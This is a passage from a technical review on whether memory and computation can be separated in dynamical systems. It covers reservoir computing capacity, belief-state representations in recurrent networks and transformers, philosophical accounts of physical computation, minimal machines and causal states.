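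The total capacity doesn't always reach the bound, however. *Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off across Quantum Reservoir Computing Frameworks* (2026) finds the trade-off in several kinds of simulated quantum system, but each kind also has a range of settings in which the total exceeds what the trade-off would allow. In one kind, a moderate rate of energy loss balances memory and nonlinearity well and gives the highest total. This need not conflict with the bound, because when the influence of a system's starting state fades too slowly, the total is below the bound and can still rise.

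The trade-off also appears in hardware. *Matching of signal, noise and hardware timescales for filtering and forecasting* (2026) reports that when the researchers processed a physical reservoir's data in larger windows, its nonlinearity eventually rose and its memory capacity declined.

### Does nonlinearity always damage memory?

Inubushi and Yoshimura (2017), in *Reservoir Computing Beyond Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off*, try to explain the trade-off without relying on a linear readout. They consider two copies of a system whose inputs differ slightly at one step. In a linear system, the difference between the states n steps later is a fixed multiple of the original difference, so one can work back to it. In a nonlinear system, the multiple also depends on all the other inputs, and they treat this dependence as noise. By a standard theorem of information theory, such noise can't increase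 how much one can learn from the later difference about the original one. They conclude that any form of nonlinearity degrades memory.

That conclusion is too strong. In the parity machine, changing one input reverses the state at every later step. The sign of the difference depends on the other inputs, but anyone who knows those inputs can recover the changed one exactly, no matter how old it is. The argument also leaves out noise in the system itself. A latch keeps its bit because its electronic gates push a slightly wrong voltage back towards 0 or 1, which a linear circuit can't do. Inubushi and Yoshimura cite work by Taro Toyoizumi on a network that uses nonlinearity to correct errors and holds its memory for a time nearly proportional to its size.

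Their experiments support a weaker claim. They had networks of 100 units compute sin(ν·x(t−τ)), where τ sets how far back the network must remember and ν sets how nonlinear the task is. Nonlinear networks did better when the task was strongly nonlinear and τ was below about 4, while linear networks did better when the task was nearly linear and τ was larger.

They then mixed linear and nonlinear units in one network, which often did better than either kind alone. In predicting the output of a chaotic laser three steps ahead, the best mixture, with only about a tenth of its units linear, had about half the error of a fully nonlinear network. Predicting further ahead required more linear units.

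A mixture of linear and nonlinear units still can't exceed a total capacity of 100, so it gets around the trade-off only by dividing that capacity in a way that suits the task. It also has no separate memory store, because the units are connected at random and a linear unit can receive signals that nonlinear units have already transformed.

### What the split depends on

Choosing a system, input distribution, set of targets and readout fixes the scores, so others can try to reproduce them. But each choice affects how much of the score counts as memory.

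The product of the delay line's three cells scored 1 at degree three and 0 at every other degree. If three quarters of the inputs are +1 and the readout may add a constant, the same product scores 1/7 at degree one, 3/7 at degree two and 3/7 at degree three. When most inputs are +1, the product tends to agree with each of them, so it now partly counts as a memory of single inputs, even though the machine hasn't changed.

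Input strength can matter even more. In *Memory Capacity of Nonlinear Recurrent Networks*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) studied networks whose units respond linearly to weak signals and saturate at −1 or +1 under strong ones. They proved that the same network has a memory capacity of N for small enough inputs but only 1 for large enough ones. Large inputs push every unit to a limit set by the present input alone, which erases information about past inputs. They conclude that memory capacity "has no practical value".

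This seems too harsh when the strength of the network's input signal is known, but it does rule out treating memory capacity as a property of the network alone. The lost capacity hasn't turned into computation either. When every unit equals the present input or its negative, only one state variable is linearly independent, so the total capacity also falls to 1.

The choice of targets matters because "degree" depends on how one expresses the input. Suppose a cell stores the cube of the latest input, and inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. With Legendre polynomials as targets, the cell scores 0.84 at degree one and 0.16 at degree three. Someone who treats the cubed signal as the input will say that the cell is pure memory, even though the cubed signal carries the same information as the original.

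If the readout can multiply the delay line's cells together, the line scores 3 at degree one, 3 at degree two and 1 at degree three. The multiplication happens in the readout, although the line now seems to compute. An invertible linear change of the state's coordinates doesn't affect the scores, but a nonlinear change can act like a new readout.

A readout can recover the parity machine's latest input by multiplying the machine's present state by its previous one, since s(t)·s(t−1) = x(t). *Reservoir Computing Generalized* (2024) proposes readouts of this general kind, nonlinear and with their own memory, for systems whose state always depends on their starting state. But the readout has to store the previous state, so some of the memory is outside the machine being tested.

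The review *Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2026) recommends reporting capacities together with the measurement procedure rather than treating them as intrinsic properties of the system. According to the review, the amount of training data and the estimation method also affect the measured capacities.

### The dispute over linear networks

In 2020, Grigoryeva, Ortega and Lukas Gonon proved that the memory capacity of a linear network equals the number of independent directions in which its inputs can move the state. If the connections are random numbers from a continuous distribution, this is almost certainly N. But for years, problems with estimating the capacity had led many studies to report other values and recommend designs, such as networks with few connections, to increase it.

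Ballarin and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two numerical errors, one of which comes from simulation. At long delays, a regression on limited data finds chance correlations even when the state contains nothing about the old input. These correlations add roughly N/(T−k) to the estimate at delay k, where N is the number of units and T is the number of steps. With 100 units, 10,000 steps and 500 delays, they add about 5 to a true total of 100. With 1,000 steps, they add about 69.

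The other error makes the capacity look too small. An input's effect on the state is multiplied by the connection matrix at each time step. In most random networks, the direction in which an older input moves the state soon becomes almost entirely a combination of the directions for newer inputs. The remainder becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero and misses a direction. Ballarin and colleagues developed a method that avoids this problem, and its results agree with the theory.

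Mathematically, memory capacity can't rank most linear networks, because nearly all of them have the maximum. But a real circuit has noise, and a trace of past input too faint for a computer's arithmetic to resolve would probably be too faint to recover from the circuit. *Organization of computation in reservoir computing* (2026) makes a similar point about nonlinear capacity, which can exist in theory but be too weak to distinguish from experimental noise. Full capacity therefore measures what an ideal observer could recover, which may be far more than a real readout can use.

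### When inputs resemble their neighbours

All of these totals assume that successive inputs are independent, but real signals usually change gradually. Suppose each input has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. A unit that copies only the present input then also partly reproduces earlier ones, and its memory capacity adds up to about 5.3, well above the limit of 1 for independent inputs. The information about the past comes from the signal itself, as in the earlier example of a unit that passes on its input. Dambre and colleagues chose independent inputs to avoid this problem. Uncorrelated targets also exist in theory for correlated inputs, but they are often impractical to construct.

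Correlation also affects what a network learns to retain. Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyzed how training changes a linear network that reads a sequence and then gives one output. In the simplest case, with a single hidden variable, the weight on an input from k steps ago is proportional to bᵏ, where b is the recurrent weight. If b is 0, the network uses only the present input. If b is positive, it adds up past inputs with fading weights. If b is negative, the weights alternate in sign, so the network responds to changes in the signal.

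Starting from small weights, training makes b positive only if

(task's dependence on the previous input) / (its dependence on the present input) > correlation between neighbouring inputs

Dependence here means the correlation between the correct output and that input. Storing the previous input helps the network only when the task requires more of it than the present input already supplies. Neither sequence length nor correlations between more distant inputs change this threshold.

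In one set of simulations, the task depended on each input 0.6 times as much as on the one after it. With independent inputs, b settled at 0.6. It settled at 0.41 when neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.3, and at zero when the correlation was 0.6. At a correlation of 0.9, b settled at −0.5, so the network became a change detector. Fokam and colleagues also found the predicted threshold in nineteen real data series, including weather, financial and brain recordings.

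Memory can still be useful when inputs are correlated. A network with only one hidden variable had to use it both to pass on the present input and to keep a trace of past inputs. When the network had two hidden variables and the correlations ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, one variable settled at b = 0.6 and the other at zero in all 100 runs. The variable at zero passed on the present input, while the other kept a trace of earlier ones.

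All of these networks are linear, so on independent test inputs they would have nonzero capacity only at degree one, whatever the value of b. By that standard, a change detector counts only as memory, even though it takes a difference between present and past inputs.

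## The view that the distinction depends on the task and the level of description

A network's memory score depends on which targets are tested. Some researchers make this kind of dependence part of the definition. They hold that a part of a system's state counts as memory or as computation only relative to a task the system performs and to the description's level of detail.

### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr thought that people often confuse different questions about the brain. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he listed four nearly independent levels of description. His *Vision* (1982) has three, which apply to any machine that processes information. The computational level covers the problem to be solved, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that solve it, and the hardware level covers the physical parts.

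The question about memory differs at each level of description. At the computational level, the question is what information about the past the task requires. At the algorithmic level, it is which variables hold that information and which operations change them. At the hardware level, it is which parts hold the information and carry out the operations.

Suppose a lamp has one button, which turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. A small computer controls the lamp and keeps a list of every press. At each new press, it counts the whole list and turns the lamp on if the total is odd.

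At the computational level, this task needs one bit of information about the past. At the algorithmic level, the computer holds a list of a thousand entries after a thousand presses. Storage and processing are clearly separate at this level, because the list only holds entries and the counting happens elsewhere. They are less clearly separate in the hardware. Ordinary computer memory holds each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so circuits must keep reading and rewriting the list, even between presses, when the program does nothing to it.

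Suppose a programmer replaces the list with a single bit that flips at each press. The lamp behaves as before and the task still needs one bit, but the program no longer has a separate store and is now the parity machine. Some disagreements about whether a machine stores or computes are therefore disagreements about the level of description. But specifying the level doesn't settle every case, because within the algorithmic level of the one-bit program, a single variable is both the record and the result.

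### Memory as keeping track of the world

Samuel Gershman's textbook chapter *Memory systems* defines memory as "computationally accessible information about the past". Gershman takes the purpose of memory to be keeping track of state, by which he means the information about the past that one needs to predict or control the future. This is the state of the world outside the animal or machine, whereas elsewhere in this report "state" means the machine's own state.

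Because this definition counts only what is accessible, the coded latch in the four-input machine holds no memory of the last write for a user who lacks the key.

An environment is fully observable if the present observation is enough to identify its state. Then

p(what happens next | all observations so far) = p(what happens next | present observation)

and a record of earlier observations can't improve the prediction. A board game with every piece in view is close to this, although a player may still carry an unfinished plan from one moment to the next. In a partially observable environment the two sides differ. Two situations can look the same now and lead to different futures, and only the past can tell them apart, so a system that has to predict well needs memory.

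The chapter's main example is a mouse that smells an odour and gets water a little later. While nothing is happening, the mouse might be waiting for water or for the next trial. It needs to know which of these it is waiting for, and how long it has been waiting, to know what to expect.

In an experiment published in 2017, Starkweather and colleagues gave mice water after a delay that varied around an average of two seconds. One group always received the water, while another received none on a tenth of trials. The researchers recorded dopamine neurons, which respond more strongly the more a reward exceeds what the animal expected. In the first group, the neurons responded less to later deliveries, as if the mice had grown surer that water was about to arrive, but in the second group they responded more to later deliveries.

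If a tenth of trials have no water, the chance that this is one of them starts at 10 per cent. After two seconds of silence, half of the deliveries would already have come, so the chance rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or 18 per cent. Once 95 per cent of deliveries would have come, it is 69 per cent. A mouse from each group could smell the same odour and wait through the same silence, but the two should expect different things. What a mouse needs to remember therefore depends on how its task works as well as on what it has observed.

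### A memory that is also a conclusion

Suppose a ball is under cup A or cup B and doesn't move. At each step a helper names a cup and is right with probability 0.8. The log-odds, ln[P(A)/P(B)], are a convenient way to keep track of the ball, and they start at 0 if both cups are equally likely. Each time the helper says A, the odds on A grow by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which adds ln 4 ≈ 1.386 to the log-odds. Each time the helper says B, the log-odds fall by the same amount.

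| Helper says | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 1.386 | 0.8 |
| A | 2.773 | 0.94 |
| B | 1.386 | 0.8 |

The probabilities in the last column are the observer's belief state, which can also be written as log-odds. This one number isn't a complete record of the helper's statements, because A, A, B leaves the same value as B, A, A or a single A, but a complete list would not improve any prediction about the ball. The number is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives for where the ball is, so the same quantity can be both a memory and the result of a computation. Gershman accepts this and describes Bayesian inference as "a mechanism for translating experience into memory".

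The best way to keep this memory depends on how the ball moves. If the ball stays put, the log-odds should stay the same until the helper speaks again, like the latch on "hold". If someone moves the ball to the other cup at every step, the log-odds should change sign each time, much as the parity machine's bit flips when every input is 1. In descriptions of the machines' inner workings, holding looked like storage and flipping looked like computation, but in this task both are ways of keeping track of the ball.

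If the ball switches cups with a probability of only 0.1 at each step, the observer should partly discount old evidence, so some forgetting is part of the inference. A probability of 0.8 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 before the helper speaks again, and the log-odds drop from 1.386 to 1.046.

Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that a linear update can track the logarithms of the beliefs exactly if the hidden situation stays fixed or changes by a permutation. If the situation changes at random, the exact update is usually nonlinear. But when random changes are rare, a linear memory can still do well by keeping a fraction 1 − δ of its old value and adding a fraction δ of the new evidence. As random changes become rarer, its error rate falls to zero about as fast as that of the best nonlinear method.

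### Do trained networks form belief states?

An ideal observer would hold a belief state, but a trained network might solve the task another way. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks with 50 units only to predict future reward in the two mouse tasks. After training, a weighted sum of the networks' activity explained 61 per cent of the variance in the ideal observer's belief state in one task and 67 per cent in the other, compared with 38 and 41 per cent before training.

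The full belief state in these tasks has 25 numbers, yet networks with just two units learned to predict reward accurately. Their activity resembled the beliefs less closely. Predicting reward therefore doesn't require the whole belief state. Someone who defines memory by the task has to decide whether the task is to predict reward or to infer the hidden state.

A decoder could also read beliefs accurately from some untrained networks, because a large enough random network contains many mixtures of its past inputs. However, an ideal observer's beliefs take longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, and activity in every trained 50-unit network followed this pattern, while activity in the untrained ones did not. Decoding a belief from a network's activity is therefore weaker evidence that the network computes it than finding that the activity changes over time as the belief does.

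Transformers are a different kind of test because they can look back at the whole sequence at each step. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained them to predict symbols from sources with hidden states. One source repeatedly produced two random bits followed by their XOR. An observer who doesn't know where the sequence started can hold 36 different beliefs about this source, and many of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next bit. The transformer still represented them differently, which kept information that would matter only for later predictions. Distances between its activity patterns closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched differences in the next prediction (R² = 0.31).

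Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same arrangements of beliefs in recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network carries its belief forward, whereas Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, give evidence that attention performs a restricted form of belief updating in parallel. In Marr's terms, finding the belief shows what information the task calls for, but not whether the network stored that belief or recomputed it from a record.

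Networks also seem to represent beliefs in fewer dimensions, even when this makes the beliefs less exact. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a single stream of symbols that combined five hidden processes. An exact belief about all five together varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. If the processes are independent, the separate beliefs lose no information, and the transformers' activity shrank to about 10 dimensions during training. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still began with separate beliefs, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions later.

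The evidence from ordinary language is more limited. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose joint activity forms a triangle or similar shape, as probabilities over three or more situations would. Five of 13 candidate groups, and none of three randomly assembled groups, passed a test of whether the position within the shape predicts the next word better than any single feature does. But when Levinson pushed the model's activity towards the corners of these shapes to change what it wrote, the random groups did about as well as most of the real ones. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

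*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote text while a hidden variable influenced its word choices. The variable had eight settings arranged in a ring and could move only to a neighbouring one. A small transformer trained on this text encoded 49 per cent of the variance in an ideal observer's beliefs. A readout of its activity identified the correct setting 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer. Another transformer, trained on text in which the variable jumped at random, encoded 41 per cent of the variance on the same documents, so most of the first transformer's 49 per cent doesn't depend on having learned the ring.

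Jerpelea also came close to mistaking leftover memory for learned structure. The average activity for the eight settings formed a ring in the right order. But just after a change, the activity may still contain traces of the previous setting, which is always a neighbour. Those traces would pull neighbouring averages together and produce a ring even without learned structure. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, this ring disappeared. A fainter one remained in other directions of the activity, and the true order fitted it better than the other 2,519 possible orders.

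### Systems that nobody designed

In all these studies, somebody set a task, either by training an animal or by choosing what a network should predict. Wolpert and Korbel (2025) point out in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* that most natural systems come with no such goal. A laptop's designer decides in advance which voltages count as 0 and 1, but nobody did this for a cell, an ant colony or a turbulent river, so scientists who say these systems compute have to infer or impose an interpretation.

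One response is to define computational states without reference to an outside observer. A forum post, *Some thoughts about natural computation and interactions*, suggests that two patterns of firing in a brain are different computational states only if they constrain the brain's future differently. This criterion doesn't depend on a task, and it is close to the definition of a machine's state used here. But it doesn't divide that state into a stored part and a processed part. The post also accepts that every dynamical system would then compute, and that one could draw the system's boundary around a neuron, a brain, or a brain and a calculator together.

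### Can a rock store and compute?

If what a system computes depends on how someone describes it, perhaps any system could compute anything under the right description. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall has the same structure as the program. Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument in 1988 and given a proof, which Shagrir (2022) sets out in *The Nature of Physical Computation*.

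Putnam's proof assumes that the exact physical condition of an object, such as a rock, never repeats. If we observe the rock at four moments, we can label its condition at each of the first three "1" and its condition at the fourth "0", so that it goes through the states 1, 1, 1, 0. The latch goes through the same states after write 1, hold, hold, write 0, and the parity machine does so after the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, so by this standard the rock has implemented both machines.

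David Chalmers replied that matching a machine's states in one run is not enough to implement it. A system's physical states must cause the right transitions, including those that would have followed from other states and inputs. This requirement also distinguishes the latch from the parity machine. Their states can follow the same sequence, but if both are at 1, another "write 1" would leave the latch at 1, while another input of 1 would switch the parity machine to 0. So there is a fact about which of the two machines a circuit implements, but Chalmers's condition doesn't determine whether to call either one a store.

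Chalmers realised that his condition was still too easy to meet, because any object with a clock, a dial and a device that records its inputs would satisfy it for any finite machine. Suppose a recorder writes down every input and does nothing else, and someone groups its possible recordings by whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s. Whenever a 1 arrives, the recording moves from one group to the other, whatever inputs came before. The recorder therefore counts as a parity machine, although it only stores its inputs and the person who grouped the recordings worked out their parity.

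To rule out such cases, Chalmers described a machine's state as a list of smaller states, each matched to a separate part of the physical system. This helps with the split between storing and processing, because a machine said to have one variable for its records and another for its calculations must have a separate part for each, and an engineer can check. Chalmers suggested that separate parts should be in separate places, but admitted that this might exclude some good cases. It could exclude neural networks that spread several variables over the same units. Matching variables to separate parts also doesn't rule out the recorder, since the parity machine has only one variable to match. Critics therefore want limits on which physical conditions one may group together. Chalmers agrees that some may be needed but finds them hard to state precisely.

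### An explicit map

Wolpert and Korbel make the interpretation part of the definition. Let f be the physical system's update and g the update of an abstract machine. An encoding φ assigns to each abstract state y a set of physical states, and these sets don't overlap. The physical system emulates the abstract machine if

f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y))

As with the translation from a cascade to the original machine, updating a state and then translating it must give the same result as translating it and then updating. Any physical state that stands for y must therefore lead to one that stands for the abstract state after y. The full version of this condition includes time explicitly, which this version omits.

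The condition does exclude some interpretations. Suppose we allow inputs and try to treat the three-cell delay line as a two-state machine that holds the parity of its cells. The states 001 and 100 both have odd parity, but after an input of 0, the first becomes 000, which is even, and the second becomes 010, which is odd. The old parity and the input don't determine the new parity, so the delay line doesn't emulate such a machine. It does emulate a two-cell delay line, because we can ignore the oldest cell.

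A physical system can still emulate many machines, sometimes infinitely many, so Wolpert and Korbel seek the whole set rather than one true computation. They also worry that the encoding might perform the computation. If the encoding already contains the answer, the physical system only has to store it, and storage would be counted as computation. They suggest limiting how long encoding and decoding may take, for example to a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This would keep very hard computations out of the encoding and decoding. But counting the 1s in a list is quick, so for easy tasks like parity, the limit doesn't distinguish a machine that counts them from the recorder, which only stores the list to be counted during decoding.

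They give an agent a memory variable and an action variable. The memory variable starts with some information about the environment and changes before the agent acts, and they call this change the computation. This gives each word a clear use, but it makes memory and computation two aspects of the same variable. They also suggest measuring how much a system computes by how far back in its past we can still find information about its present, which most people would call the length of its memory.

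### What a part is for and what it represents

Piccinini's mechanistic account in *Physical Computation* (2015) avoids the rock problem by requiring a purpose. On this account, a computing system is a mechanism that has the function of computing, and a rock has no such function. The system follows rules that depend on differences within physical quantities such as voltages, but not on the particular material. Piccinini also argues that a system can compute without representing anything.

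On this account, a memory would be a component whose function is to keep something for later, and one could identify it without knowing what its contents mean. This works well for a laptop's drive, but in the model of the desert ant the same cells serve as memory and perform computation. It is also unclear whether training a network for its final output gives each hidden unit its own function. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley disputes another part of the account, the requirement that computation be independent of the material.

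Shagrir accepts that requirement but doubts that having a function makes something a computer. He argues that a computing system must represent something, and that relations among its states must mirror relations in what they represent. A rock or a stomach may implement a simple machine, but its states represent nothing, so it doesn't compute. What a system represents also helps determine which computation it performs when it implements several at once.

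One of Shagrir's examples is the network that keeps the eyes still between movements. Neuroscientists call it a memory network because it holds the current eye position. It does this by adding up brief signals about eye velocity, much as the ant adds up its steps, and this adding mirrors the way the eye's own velocity adds up to its position. Shagrir counts the network as a computing system, so on his account a system can be both a memory and a computer.

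After A, A, B, the log-odds for the observer with the two cups are 1.386 because the helper has said A once more than B. The same number can therefore represent either a tally of what the helper said or the odds on where the ball is. The observer can use it as a memory to answer which cup the helper named more often, or as a conclusion when choosing a cup. Neither use requires any change to the number or to the rule that updates it.

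## Whether the distinction survives a change of description

The observer with the two cups could have written down everything the helper said and worked out the odds only when choosing a cup. Someone watching the choices could not tell this method from keeping a running total, though it involves storing much more.

### Moving work between update and readout

Suppose a machine receives up to ten bits, one at a time. After each bit it outputs 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. An engineer could build it in at least three ways.

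| What the machine keeps | States | Work at each input | Work at readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole string | 2,047 | Add the new bit to the list | Work out the parity of the list |
| The number of 1s | 11 | Add the input to the count | Check whether the count is odd |
| The running parity | 2 | Flip the bit if the input is 1 | None |

The first design needs so many states because there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 strings of ten bits or fewer, including the empty string. All three designs give the same outputs for every input sequence, so nobody could tell them apart from outside. Internally, the first works like the lamp's program that kept a list of presses, and the last is the parity machine.

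Designers of attention layers face a similar choice. Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Geometric State Space, Memory Representation and Architectures* that ordinary attention keeps every key and value for later queries to read, while linear attention adds them into fixed-size tables as they arrive. The two compute different functions, so here moving the work also changes the behaviour. But Xu and Wang also point out that two different memories can give the same response to every query. For example, if an ordinary attention layer stores every item twice, its weighted averages stay the same. Some of what a system stores may therefore make no difference to what it does.

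### The least memory that a behaviour requires

In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode found a way to strip out such differences. Call two input histories u and v equivalent if no later inputs can reveal which one occurred:

output after u then w = output after v then w, for every continuation w

Two input histories are equivalent if every continuation, including the empty one, gives the same output after both. They remain equivalent when the same input is added to each, so the groups of equivalent histories can serve as the states of a machine. No machine with the same behaviour can have fewer states, because it would have to reach the same state after two histories that are not equivalent, and would then give a wrong output for some continuation of one of them. Any other machine with the same behaviour and equally few states differs only in the names of its states.

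We can find this minimal machine by grouping states by their present output, then splitting any group whose members later produce different outputs. For the ten-bit task, we first divide the 2,047 strings into an even group and an odd group. Adding the same bit to two strings in the same group never separates them, so we can stop at two states, or one bit. For the delay line, the present output shows only the rightmost cell, which gives two groups. The next output splits these into four, and the one after that into eight. The delay line therefore needs all eight of its states, or three bits.

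This supports the view that memory is a measurable quantity. The list of up to ten inputs takes about 11 bits, but the task requires only one, and the other ten come from the design. The minimum memory still depends on which inputs and outputs we count, much as memory did for Ashby's two observers. Once we fix those, it no longer depends on anyone's interpretation.

It doesn't separate storing from computing, however. The latch and the parity machine both need exactly one bit.

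### One minimal machine, two places for the work

Even a minimal machine doesn't show where the computing happens. If the delay line's readout outputs the parity of its three cells, all eight states are still necessary, because anyone who knows the new inputs can work out all three stored bits from the present output and the next two.

Now rename the states. Instead of the last three inputs, let the cells hold the latest input (p₁), the parity of the latest two (p₂) and the parity of all three (p₃). The update becomes

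p₁(t) = x(t)

p₂(t) = x(t) XOR p₁(t−1)

p₃(t) = x(t) XOR p₂(t−1)

and the readout only has to copy p₃. Here is the same run in both descriptions, starting from 000:

| Input | Last three inputs | Their parity | p₁p₂p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 111 |
| 1 | 110 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 011 | 0 | 010 |
| 1 | 101 | 0 | 110 |

In the first description, the update only moves bits along and the readout computes. In the second, the update computes and the readout only copies. The states of the two descriptions correspond one to one, so switching between them only renames the states. A well-defined distinction must at least survive renaming, but the claim that this machine stores in its update and computes in its readout holds only in the first description.

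This result supports the view that storing and processing can't be separated, and it is a problem for anyone trying to find separate parts in a bare table of states. The several cascades that can replace one machine raised a similar problem. But an engineer who builds the two versions will still get two different circuits, one with XOR gates after the cells and one with XOR gates between them, so the division into parts belongs to the circuit and the table doesn't determine it.

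### An amount of computation needs a cost

Behaviour alone determines neither where computation happens nor how much of it there is, even though both circuits use two XOR gates. The amount has no upper limit, because a machine can always do unnecessary work, such as flipping a bit and flipping it back. It has a lower limit only once we choose what counts as a step. If looking up one entry in a table is a step, every finite machine needs only one step per input, so the latch, the parity machine and the delay line all compute the same amount.

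Counting the logic gates needed for each machine's update gives a finer measure of how much it computes. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and a standard XOR circuit uses four of them, so the parity machine needs four gates. The latch also needs four NAND gates in the standard design, if it has one wire for the bit to be written and another that selects writing or holding. The delay line needs none. If AND and XOR gates are available instead, the parity machine needs one gate and the latch three. So by this measure the latch, which most people would call a store, computes at least as much as the parity machine.

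The choice of resource measure also affects how the designs for the ten-bit task compare. Suppose someone asks for the parity only once, after the tenth bit, and we ignore the wiring that puts each bit in its cell.

- By number of operations, the two designs tie. The list needs nine XORs at the end, while the running parity needs nine along the way.
- By circuit size, the running parity wins, because it can use one XOR gate over and over, while a circuit that handles the whole list at once needs nine.
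- By depth, which is the number of gates a signal must pass through in a row, the running parity needs one after the last bit arrives and the list needs four.

The list machine does 45 XORs in total if someone asks for the parity after every bit and it recomputes it from scratch each time. If nobody asks, it does none, while the running parity machine still does nine XORs to compute a result that is never used.

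A more general measure is Charles Bennett's logical depth, the running time of the shortest program that produces an object. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, discuss it among the remedies for a weakness in measuring complexity by program length. A short program can produce any number of digits of π, but its length doesn't reflect the growing time and storage needed to run it. Logical depth measures the time, but no general procedure can calculate an object's logical depth.

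So the amount of computation can be well-defined, but only relative to a chosen measure of the resources used. This fits the view that the distinction depends on the task and the level of description. It fits less well with the view that memory and computation are both measurable quantities, because the system's behaviour alone determines the minimum memory.

### Causal states

With a random source, the same past can have many futures, so Myhill and Nerode's test needs a change. The version that James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989 compares probabilities. Two pasts are equivalent if

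P(future | first past) = P(future | second past)

for every possible future. The groups of equivalent pasts are now called causal states. Their entropy, given how often the process is in each one, is its statistical complexity. Shalizi and Crutchfield treat this number as a measure of how much the process remembers on average.

Consider a source that emits 0s and 1s at random, except that its 1s always come in runs of even length. After a 0 or a finished pair of 1s, it is equally likely to emit a 0 or a 1. After the first 1 of a pair, it must emit another 1. It has two causal states, one for an even number of 1s since the last 0 and one for an odd number. The source is in the even state two thirds of the time, so its statistical complexity is 0.92 bits.

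Someone could instead store the exact length of the current run of 1s, which predicts equally well but takes 2.92 bits on average. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in general that no other set of states predicts better than the causal states, and that any set that predicts as well has at least as much entropy. Each state in such a set lies inside one causal state, apart from histories with zero probability. Here, run lengths of 0, 2, 4 and so on all belong to the even state. The causal states are the only set that combines the best prediction with the least entropy. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* accordingly distinguishes the states a predictor needs from those that happen to appear in some representation of it.

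These theorems apply to processes with discrete steps and values whose statistics don't change over time. Even for these processes, a tiny change in the inputs can change the result. If we record only the parity machine's states while fair coin flips drive it, the record is also a series of fair coin flips, with one causal state and a complexity of 0 bits. If 49.9 per cent of the inputs are 1s, the machine is slightly more likely to stay in its current state than to switch, so its two states have different futures and the complexity is 1 bit. No realistic experiment would detect the difference between the two records. Counting the inputs as part of the history, as Myhill and Nerode did, gives 1 bit in both cases.

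Shalizi and Crutchfield note that predicting a process backwards in time may require a different amount of memory from predicting it forwards. They also grant that the best rule for some tasks doesn't use the causal states at all. The networks that learned to predict a mouse's reward with only two units had a narrower task of this kind, so they didn't need the whole belief state.

An observer who starts watching in the middle of a run of 1s can't tell which state the source is in until a 0 arrives. Until then, the probability they assign to the even state alternates between a half and two thirds. These temporary beliefs are called transient states, and *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes them as reflecting the computational effort needed to synchronise with the process. They are states, so one could equally describe them as memory of the 1s seen so far.

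### Changing coordinates in a continuous system

In a continuous system, there are far more ways to redescribe a state. A linear system has the form

s(t) = A·s(t−1) + B·x(t)

y(t) = C·s(t)

where A, B and C are fixed matrices. We can describe the same state by other numbers, z, with s = T·z for any invertible matrix T. The matrices then become T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT.

Let the delay line's cells hold ordinary numbers, a, b and c, with the newest on the left. New coordinates can be the sums of pairs: p = a + b, q = b + c and r = c + a. The update is now

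p(t) = x(t) + [p(t−1) − q(t−1) + r(t−1)] / 2

q(t) = p(t−1)

r(t) = x(t) + [p(t−1) + q(t−1) − r(t−1)] / 2

and the output is (q + r − p)/2. If the cells hold 1, 0 and 1, the new coordinates are 1, 1 and 2, and the output is 1 in both descriptions.

In the original coordinates, one cell holds the input from two steps ago. In the new coordinates, no single cell holds it, because each cell mixes two inputs, though the output formula still recovers it exactly. The state therefore carries that input in both descriptions, but a single cell stores it in only one.

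Several other facts stay the same:

- The response to an input k steps later is C·Aᵏ·B in the old coordinates. In the new ones every T meets a T⁻¹ and cancels, so the response is unchanged. For the delay line it is 1 at k = 2 and 0 otherwise.
- The smallest number of state variables that can produce this response, called the minimal order, is still three.
- The eigenvalues of A, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state along certain directions, are the same. All three are 0 for the delay line, whose inputs vanish completely after three steps. For the running average the eigenvalue is ρ, the rate at which traces fade.

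These facts describe how much a system retains and for how long, and the linear memory capacities from earlier also survive the change of description. None of them determines whether a variable is storage or computation. For instance, a variable that only holds its value has an eigenvalue of 1, and so does one that keeps a running total of steps, as in the desert ant.

### When nonlinearity picks out the units

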